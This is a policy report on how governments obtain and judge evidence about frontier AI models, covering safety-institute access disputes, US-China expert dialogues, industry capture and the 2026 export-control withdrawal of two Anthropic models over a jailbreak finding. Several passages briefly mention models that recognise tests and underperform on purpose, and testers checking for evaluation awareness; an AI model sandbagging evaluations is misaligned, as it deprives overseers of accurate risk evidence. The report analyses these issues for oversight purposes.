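In September 2026, UK AISI's access to new models became a diplomatic matter. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra shortly before. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

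Later that month, the dispute spread to OpenAI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from both companies before British testers saw them, "because they're American companies". By 11 October, the White House had reversed its position and the British government was preparing to call for international regulation of AI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given an assurance that the institute would keep its access.

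Britain kept its access, but the dispute showed how easily that access could be lost. UK AISI can gather its own evidence on unreleased American models only as long as the companies agree and the US government does not object. If Britain proposed rules that the United States disliked, the American government could weaken the British case by delaying the tests, without changing any results. This makes the institute vulnerable to capture, though nothing suggests that the September dispute altered a finding.

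### How much the institutes can offer a negotiation

The best argument for institutes is that they can compare rival companies' models under the same conditions. UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined two years of results for governments, industry and the public. The report found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Companies can report on their own models, but officials can't easily compare the results if the companies used different tests. An institute also lets a government check whether a company is exaggerating a danger or playing it down.

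Few governments have this option. The network's nine national members and the EU cover only a minority of the UN's 193 member states, and their capacity varies widely. The report on the third joint test, the network's largest, lists 70 contributors from nine participants. Most delegations will have to rely on another country's institute, a scientific panel or the companies. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 policy dialogue generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the institutes.

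Some researchers would give the institutes much more power. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would require developers of the largest models to submit to audits. An international network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would no longer depend on voluntary access, but the network would need tests good enough to justify stopping a company's work. The paper quotes UK AISI's warning that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

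They also discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that a dangerous-capability test is more informative when a model does poorly than when it does well. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be no help in a laboratory. Righetti therefore suggests starting from evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial with novices, and designing practical tests from there. The argument is weaker for models that can recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

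Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals the same review covers, would instead put the burden of proof on developers, which is one of the approaches described in the 2025 Safety Report. A company that refused access to outside testers would then find it harder to make its case. Under the present voluntary system, a refusal leaves the government without a result.

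## Which people carry the knowledge in person?

Delegates often have unexpected questions that a test report does not answer. Some of the people who can answer them work for a government, permanently or on loan. Others talk to foreign experts in private, non-binding meetings.

### Six roles

Titles and contracts differ between countries, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Role | Who usually pays | Typical length | Drafts text? |
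|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on secondment | The home employer, often with a contribution from the host | Up to two years, renewable | Yes, under an official |
| Scientist in a government unit | The government | Fixed term or permanent | Test reports and briefings, rarely treaty wording |
| Technical adviser in a delegation | The adviser's own government | As long as the talks | Mostly comments |
| Special envoy | The government or organisation that appoints them | As long as the appointing leader wants | Negotiates and approves text |
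| Fellow | A foundation or public programme | One or two years | Often, if the host office allows it |
| Trainer | Donors, governments or course fees | Hours to weeks | No |

The European Commission, which includes the EU's AI Office, takes experts on secondment mainly from national administrations. The home employer keeps paying the salary and the Commission adds an allowance. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies on similar terms, and the lender and the agency can share the cost.

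Britain hired scientists directly. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that later became UK AISI. Two months earlier, he had published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". China gives some scientists a more direct hand in writing rules. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Lab, also leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*

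Special envoys have more authority than technical advisers and usually less time for detail. France's envoy is Anne Bouverot, and the UN's is Amandeep Singh Gill. China's Foreign Ministry has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke at a conference in Xi'an in August, according to the ministry. Sun also heads the ministry's arms control department, which suggests that Beijing sees AI diplomacy partly as a security matter.

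Much of an envoy's work is translating between scientists and policymakers. At a session in February 2026, Bouverot explained that forecasts about jobs matter to governments because a basic income may be the right response if AI eliminates jobs, while retraining makes more sense if it changes them. At the same session, Bengio admitted that scientists find it difficult to write for policymakers and need repeated feedback from people who know both science and policy (Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026)).

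Training for diplomats ranges from online courses, such as those of the Geneva-based DiploFoundation, to one-off events. On 5 February 2026, diplomats from Kenya, South Korea and Britain co-hosted a two-hour breakfast in New York where ambassadors met experts and industry representatives. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), the United Nations Foundation's summary of the meeting, says policymakers need clear priorities from scientists rather than exhaustive detail, and an account of the assumptions behind experts' disagreements. The summary doesn't attribute these requests to anyone, so readers can't tell whether they came from the diplomats or the companies present.

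### What participants can know about their own influence

People who took part in a negotiation can usually report what they argued, whom they met and what they learned. They are much less reliable on whether they changed a minister's mind, because the minister may have heard the same advice from others or agreed from the start. Advisers who failed to persuade anyone also seldom write about it, so published accounts make advice look more effective than it is. Checking these accounts against dates and documents can correct for some of this.

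In September 2023, Hogarth announced an advisory board for the taskforce that included Bengio. At the Bletchley summit that November, the British government named Bengio as chair of the new Safety Report. The sequence suggests that being known to the taskforce helped him, although he was an obvious candidate anyway, as a Turing Award winner who had spoken publicly about the risks.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a clearer case of experts influencing a government. In 2024, foreign contacts told China it would need an AI safety institute to be considered for the new international network. Some leading Chinese specialists then pressed their government to create one. Sheehan reports in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that ministries argued for months, apparently over who would own it. They settled on an association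 of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025.

Sheehan's account relies partly on unnamed sources, but the public outcome fits it. The specialists got a new body, though a weaker one than they wanted, and China is still not in the network. It is unclear whether the association has any power its members lacked before. The foreign contacts seem to have provided an incentive more than a technical argument.

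Participants also credit one another. When the UN Panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026, Maria Ressa pointed out Tony Oweke in the audience as the man who "negotiated this panel into existence" for the developing countries, according to UN Transcripts. But Oweke says the richer countries won most of the arguments about the Panel's design, so Ressa's tribute is better evidence of his standing with the scientists than of his effect on the resolution. She also adopted his question, whether science can stay independent of politics and industry, as the Panel's central one, so in this case a negotiator influenced the scientists.

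### Unofficial dialogues

Diplomats call talks between private experts "Track 2", or "Track 1.5" when serving officials join them. AI was on the agenda at a Track 1.5 meeting between China and the United States in Beijing in August 2026, and the participants included Chinese agencies and the Asia Society (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)).

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the early meetings, the first of them in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Because the participants draft and sign their own statements, the text is not binding, but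 it can be much more specific than anything their governments would accept.

The best-documented talks are the ones on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since October 2019. After 11 rounds, several participants described them at a public event in January 2025. The automatic transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is garbled in places but shows how the talks worked.

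Early on, each side wrote memos for the other, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considered these among the most useful documents. If each country believes the other doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead, both have a reason to cut corners on safety. A memo showing that the other side does understand the dangers weakens that reason.

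The teams also played through crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote accident scenarios that did not reveal whether China or the United States was at fault. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, said the exercises had taught him that AI could speed up good information in a war but also cause an escalation nobody wanted. His statement about his own thinking is more reliable than a claim about a minister's thinking would be. Nobody at the event named an official who had changed position because of the talks.

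The teams' third piece of work was a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who worked on it, valued it for showing where the two sides' ideas of risk differed, for example over "meaningful human control". Governments have not done the same. After the summit in September 2026, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but China's announcement kept the usual term.

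Unofficial talks can continue when governments stop speaking. While the official AI dialogue stalled after 2024, exchanges between think tanks, experts and companies stayed fairly active, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Politics can still hinder them. Xiao Qian, who was at the first Tsinghua meeting, admitted that tension between the United States and China had limited its progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder.

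What delegates learn this way can also become outdated. In January 2025, the moderator at Brookings had the impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. By September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy was writing in *Foreign Policy* that leaders of frontier laboratories in both countries were speaking openly about preparing for it.

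### Did unofficial talks prepare the nuclear statement?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stated in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024)). China had never made this statement before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

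Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who led the American team in the Brookings talks, said at the January event that human control of nuclear launches was one of the points the teams had agreed on. He was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and seemed to attribute the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

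The dates favour Kahl's more modest version. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an essay published shortly before the first official talks in May 2024, reports that the two teams already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons. They had worked discreetly, partly to give their governments the confidence to discuss such matters directly. The essay describes the glossary as something the teams had seen a need for, and they didn't publish it until that August. The principle therefore cannot have come from the glossary, though the glossary may have made later conversations easier.

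The American government hardly needed persuading. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had publicly committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year before the Lima statement, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with China. Another expert thought that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to them (Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023)). Beijing's decision to endorse human control publicly, and the timing of that decision, need more explanation.

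In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) think each country wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. If so, persuasion by anyone played little part. The White House's readout mentions the official AI dialogue and the countries' support for each other's UN resolutions, but no private talks. This omission proves little, since governments rarely credit think tanks in summit statements.

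The Brookings talks may well have shown both governments that the subject was safe to raise. Kahl had moved from the Pentagon to the dialogue, so the American team had someone who knew how to reach officials, and the Chinese team presumably had its own contacts. But there is no public evidence that the talks caused the statement. A briefing note from either government that cited the talks would strengthen the case considerably, as would a Chinese official's account of when Beijing decided to agree.

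### Who advised the official talks in 2026?

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 ended badly. The usual American explanation is that the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) and MacCarthy and Schonander both describe such a mismatch.

The participant lists make the contrast less sharp. According to Sheehan, the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, which also included the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The American team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China evidently sent technical agencies, though a list of agencies doesn't show who could explain a test result.

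Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, which many unofficial visitors had been helping to prepare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, for instance, is a first-person account of a trip that combined a philosopher's arguments for restraint with a technical case for monitoring AI systems in layers. But MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point was Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities. That disclosure probably did more to bring the governments together than any single visit.

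Economic officials then led the talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). China Daily's account of the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is about trade and has one sentence on AI, at the end. Sheehan adds that Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, reportedly helped arrange the dialogue, although his ministry has little to do with AI policy.

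These accounts name no technical adviser on either side. Specialists may have briefed the principals beforehand, and governments often keep such names private. But the agenda clearly requires specialists. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the planned channel for AI incidents or what would happen after an alert. Whoever answers an alert will have to judge quickly whether a model's behaviour is dangerous or only unusual.

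The right person is hard to find partly because of how governments are organised. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the US nor China has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. Sheehan sees a related problem in China, where the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and the powerful have little experience of such talks. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister and former AI scientist, to the Bletchley summit. It sent a vice premier to the Paris summit, who had far more authority but no background in AI science.

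The summit in Shenzhen in November shows where an adviser could have helped. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same interview he limited the agreement to "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone could not choose a target without a person under the first version, but perhaps could under the second. An outsider cannot tell from Bessent's remarks alone which version the presidents meant.

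### A small circle

The same people and organisations are active in several of these channels. Bengio helped convene the International Dialogues, advised the British taskforce, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Andrew Yao also helped convene the dialogues and is prominent in China's safety association. The Asia Society takes part in semi-official talks with China and publishes advice on how to conduct official ones. If several of them give a minister the same advice, it may come from the same discussions rather than from independent judgments.

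People also move between governments and companies. MacCarthy and Schonander name Tarun Chhabra of the White House as one of two officials who led the American team in Geneva. Chhabra later joined Anthropic to run its national security policy. Meserole left Brookings for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by his own count he has taken part in all 11 rounds of the dialogue with Tsinghua. A foreign participant who speaks frankly to an official or a scholar may therefore later find that person working for a developer, though neither move is evidence that a company influenced the talks.

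Funders can have interests too. Forrest made his fortune in iron ore, which his company sells mostly to China, so he would benefit from calm relations between Beijing and the West. In Washington, the Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government and congressional offices. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. A funder can influence what fellows prioritise without instructing them, by choosing a programme that selects people who already share its priorities, though that influence alone is not capture.

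The usual defence is that very few people have the necessary skills, and it has some merit. After five years of the Tsinghua dialogue, Xiao Qian counted a pool of nearly 30 experts on the Chinese side and, it seems, just over 20 on the American side. A government that excluded everyone with a past employer, grant or friendship in the field might have nobody left who could explain how a frontier model works.

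The shortage of experts is a good reason to employ people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify hiding those conflicts. Delegations could disclose who pays their advisers, and organisers of unofficial talks could do the same for their participants. A stricter rule would let experts with a stake in the outcome comment on a text but not draft it. That would make little difference to a large ministry, but a small delegation might have only one person who understands the subject, on loan from a university or paid by a foundation. Its officials would then have to write the technical passages themselves.

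## What do AI companies tell governments, and how much can governments check?

Governments get most of their information about the leading AI models from the companies that build them. Companies developed 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the UN Panel. They also design most of the safety tests and largely decide which results governments see. The law requires some disclosures, but otherwise "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess under common standards.

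Many regulators would struggle to check what AI companies tell them even if the companies shared their internal records. A policy brief from Mila reports that regulators have trouble recruiting specialists because private employers pay more.

### From an internal test to a minister's speech

A developer's staff might give its new model 40 tasks to test whether it could help someone break into computer networks. The model might complete 12 tasks with its safeguards off and 2 with them on.

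By this point, the staff have already picked the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the result that would count as dangerous. The UN Panel notes that developers define their own risk thresholds, without standard evaluations or outside verification. For example, OpenAI rated o1's biological risk on a scale it had written itself. Outsiders can check almost nothing at this stage unless a government institute has access to the model before release.

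Next, the developer publishes a report on the model, often called a system card. Suppose it gives the result of 2 out of 40 and describes the test in a paragraph. Outsiders can look for contradictions and compare the report with earlier ones. If the developer used a public benchmark, they can rerun it on the released model, provided they know the exact settings. They cannot repeat a test whose tasks are secret, and they cannot learn about the 12 successes. Companies can also publish less. Experts interviewed for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

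The company's policy staff then tell officials in private briefings that the model gives attackers little help, which is true only of the protected model. Officials in the room can ask for the underlying data, but they have to know that a second set of results might exist. People outside the room can at best find out that the meeting took place. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that high-level European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry, but a register doesn't show what anyone claimed in those meetings.

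Finally, a minister announces in a speech that testing has shown the new models to be safe. Anyone can read the system card and see that it supports a much narrower claim. But if the minister relied on the briefing, which isn't public, a foreign delegate who hears the speech can still check it only against the system card. The system card left out the 12 successes, the briefing left out the safeguards, and the speech turned a result about cyberattacks into one about safety in general, all of which could happen without anyone lying.

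### Access to leaders

Executives can also talk directly to heads of government. On the second day of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held closed sessions with a small group of governments and companies. They backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. China had signed the summit's declaration the day before but was not among the governments that backed the testing plan. The published statement records the outcome and the participants but not who argued for what, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies narrowed the plan.

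At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Where appropriate, they would share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". This wording is much more useful to Washington or Beijing than to a country with no leading developer, whose delegates can read the published frameworks but are not promised access to the evidence behind them.

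France went further at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, inviting executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, along with several start-ups. Tanner and colleagues call the move unprecedented. The leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with technology executives over a working lunch. Such a conversation can quickly give a leader a sense of what is coming, but doubtful claims are hard to correct afterwards because the specialists who might spot them are usually not present.

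Two weeks later, on 2 July, Rwandan president Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the International Telecommunication Union launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which gave some companies a more lasting seat alongside governments. Its roughly 44 members include executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy and Anthropic's Jack Clark, as well as the leaders of countries including Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The companies know a great deal about building digital infrastructure, but several of them sell it, so their advice on what poorer countries need deserves a second opinion.

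By contrast, the states negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention moved the drafting in January 2023 to a group that only potential parties to the convention could join. This excluded civil society organisations from the drafting, though they had observer status and could still comment in the full committee. According to press reports at the time, the United States had asked for the closed format so that its negotiating positions would not become public.

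The rule also shut out companies, but applying the same formal procedure to everyone can still leave access quite unequal. A company that can speak to a president over lunch, or to a trade ministry at any time, loses less from a closed drafting group than a human rights organisation with two staff members does.

### What experts say about industry influence

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence producing a policy outcome that harms the public interest, so access alone is not capture. This definition is broader than the one used so far, which concerns changes to evidence, because it also covers harmful policies that a company gets through donations or friendships without altering any finding.

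The team conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society. Most of the experts worked in the United States. These were the mechanisms they mentioned most often:

| Mechanism | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company steers officials towards its customers' use of AI and away from its own models |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet legislators in private |
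| Academic capture | 10 | A company funds research that suits it |
| Information management | 9 | A company shares good results and withholds bad ones |
| Status | 7 | A politician adopts the views of a famous executive |
| Media capture | 7 | A company pays for sponsored articles |

The imaginary system card is an example of information management. Agenda-setting can be harder to notice, because every statement may be accurate. One interviewee complained that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. The same could happen in a negotiation about AI if delegates spend all their time on how to measure a risk and never discuss who should be responsible for it.

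The numbers reflect what experts worried about, not how often each mechanism works. The interviewer showed participants a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Even so, most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured.

Most of them feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to keep out competitors, the version of capture that critics of AI regulation often warn about. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator but agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules. It adds that a regulator could come under pressure from other groups whose income AI threatens, such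 as lawyers, teachers and media companies.

### Newer evidence

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities, civil society groups and others had sent to US agencies. Companies' comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and more legal sources. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence than the others.

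This counts against one theory of capture, at least for this route. But Tran and colleagues counted references in public comments, excluding attached reports, and couldn't see what companies said in meetings. Their result also isn't entirely reassuring, because an official who reads a company's comment gets fewer sources to check than one who reads a university's.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. They found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture. The Reuters articles from around the Paris summit averaged about three instances each, compared with about two in the earlier periods.

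These figures depend on how the articles were labelled and chosen. Two people labelled each article. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that the researchers had collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The mechanisms also include "playing victim", meaning public complaints about unfair rules, which a company can make even when no capture occurs. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as evidence that capture is increasing.

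### Who pays for the research

Companies also influence the research available to scientific panels. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Corporate safety research focuses more on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. A panel that summarises the literature fairly may therefore say more about alignment and testing than about problems that appear in use, whatever its members' priorities.

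*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that papers funded by large technology companies are cited more often, are more insular, and focus more on recent work. Being cited more doesn't make a paper biased, and companies may fund better researchers or give them computing power that others lack. But a panel with three months to write a report will probably start with well-known papers, and company-funded papers are more likely to be among them.

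Researchers who study AI products often need data that only the developer has, whereas climate scientists can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this dependence as unusual among global scientific problems. The industry that might face regulation controls the data and also funds much of the research.

### Lobbying on the EU's code of practice

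The drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows in detail how companies negotiate over technical rules. The code is voluntary and sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen experts began leading the drafting in September 2024, and hundreds of organisations commented.

Developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, about 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and did not receive the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance through an app and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants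 heavily outnumbered developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl campaign against corporate lobbying, so they had a reason to look for misconduct. But they also had confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the risks that developers must assess to the optional ones. The third draft made that change. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from the same source, such as a trade association.

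It is less clear that the request caused the change. The Commission had already committed to cutting regulation, and the US government was pressing it to weaken the code. Tran and colleagues, citing earlier work on capture, point out that a rule that matches one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. The same caution applies to LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, which compares a later set of EU proposals with technology companies' positions.

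In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that drafts of the code on AI models were weakening the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They knew what the law was meant to achieve, but they were also defending their own work.

The companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials had come to treat signatures from large companies as the measure of the code's success. A company could then ask for concessions in return for its signature, much as a single state can in talks that require consensus. Months before the text was final, Meta announced that it would not sign. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati also report that a few leading American companies had exclusive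 access to the latest version. They point out that the Commission also had strong leverage, because the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code.

The people who handled the comments may also have had a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about three outside organisations the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One of the three, the consultancy Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Nobody has shown that a summary favoured a client, but the drafters would have had trouble noticing if one did.

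### The models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a technical finding, and almost nobody else could see the evidence. Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented.

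The restriction covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Because restricting access by nationality was difficult, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said officials told it the reason was research on a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company reviewed the technique and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had received no evidence of actual harm and did not think "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified a recall. The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared towards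 attacks.

The government's account was about Anthropic's conduct as much as its models' capabilities. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The two sides may therefore have been arguing about different questions, since a company can respond poorly even to a narrow jailbreak.

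Both Anthropic and the administration had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was losing business every day that the models were off. The administration had clashed with the company before, and Lawfare noted that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. That makes a purely technical explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't show that the vulnerability was harmless. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department under secretary, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

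Foreign governments could learn very little. The US government had not published the order, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Foreign governments could read Anthropic's statement and the comments of unnamed officials, but they couldn't test the models, which were offline. By Mayer Brown's description of the letter, Anthropic would also have needed a licence to give a British or Japanese government tester access, because the tester was a foreign person. A foreign institute could have tested GPT-5.5, but without the jailbreak technique and the withdrawn models, it could not have checked whether GPT-5.5 offered the same capability.

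On 17 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended the working lunch in Évian while the restrictions were still in force. The G7 leaders could ask him about the finding in person, but he represented one side of the dispute.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* (Washington Examiner) reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards, but *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business) said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The new safeguards suggest there was room for improvement, but a company might add them anyway to get its products back on the market. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous these models were, though it gives diplomats good reason to believe that the United States can cut off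 access to a model overnight.

### What companies can offer, and what outside testers could add

Governments would be less informed if they excluded companies from these discussions. Only the developer knows how it trained a model, which safeguards failed during development and how people use the product. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. One of their interviewees, a former congressional staffer, recalled experts from a cryptocurrency exchange who gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited their employer. Officials need enough knowledge of their own to tell the two apart.

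Companies have also publicised risks when it might have been easier to stay silent. Anthropic publicised the software vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found, and OpenAI publicised its agents' break-ins. Anthropic's announcement also advertised a powerful product, so OpenAI's is better evidence of candour. Outsiders cannot learn from either announcement what else the company knows. If governments respond to a reported weakness with a sudden recall, companies may be more reluctant to report the next one.

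Independent testing could correct much of this bias, but how much depends on what the testers are allowed to see:

| Testers can use | They can check | They may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Whether it behaves as the company describes | Abilities hidden by safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | What it could do for someone who gets round them | Deliberate underperformance |
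| The model's internal activity | Signs of dishonesty or evaluation awareness | Results the company withheld |
| The company's test records | Whether it published a fair selection | Risks that nobody tested for |

Government institutes sometimes get the second kind of access under voluntary agreements, but the third is rarer. The fourth would immediately reveal the 12 successes missing from the imaginary system card. Companies would also find it the most uncomfortable, because test records can contain trade secrets and instructions that an attacker could use.

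Deeper access doesn't guarantee independence. Auditors who depend on developers for their next contract have a reason to go easy on them, and some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about how closely auditors and companies already mix at the same events. Public funding would reduce that financial dependence. Testers would also need permission to share their results with other governments, or the results would stay with the company and its home state.

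A government without such access can still ask a company, in writing, which dangerous-capability tests it ran on a model, which results it left out of the published report, and whether the safeguards were on during the tests. The company may refuse or give an incomplete answer. But officials can compare a written answer with later disclosures and show it to other delegations, which they can't do with a remark made in conversation.

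## How well can negotiators use the evidence they are given?

A company's written answers help a delegation only if one of its members can judge them. Nobody seems to have counted how many delegations include someone who can read an evaluation, so outsiders have to rely on indirect figures.

### Membership is not skill

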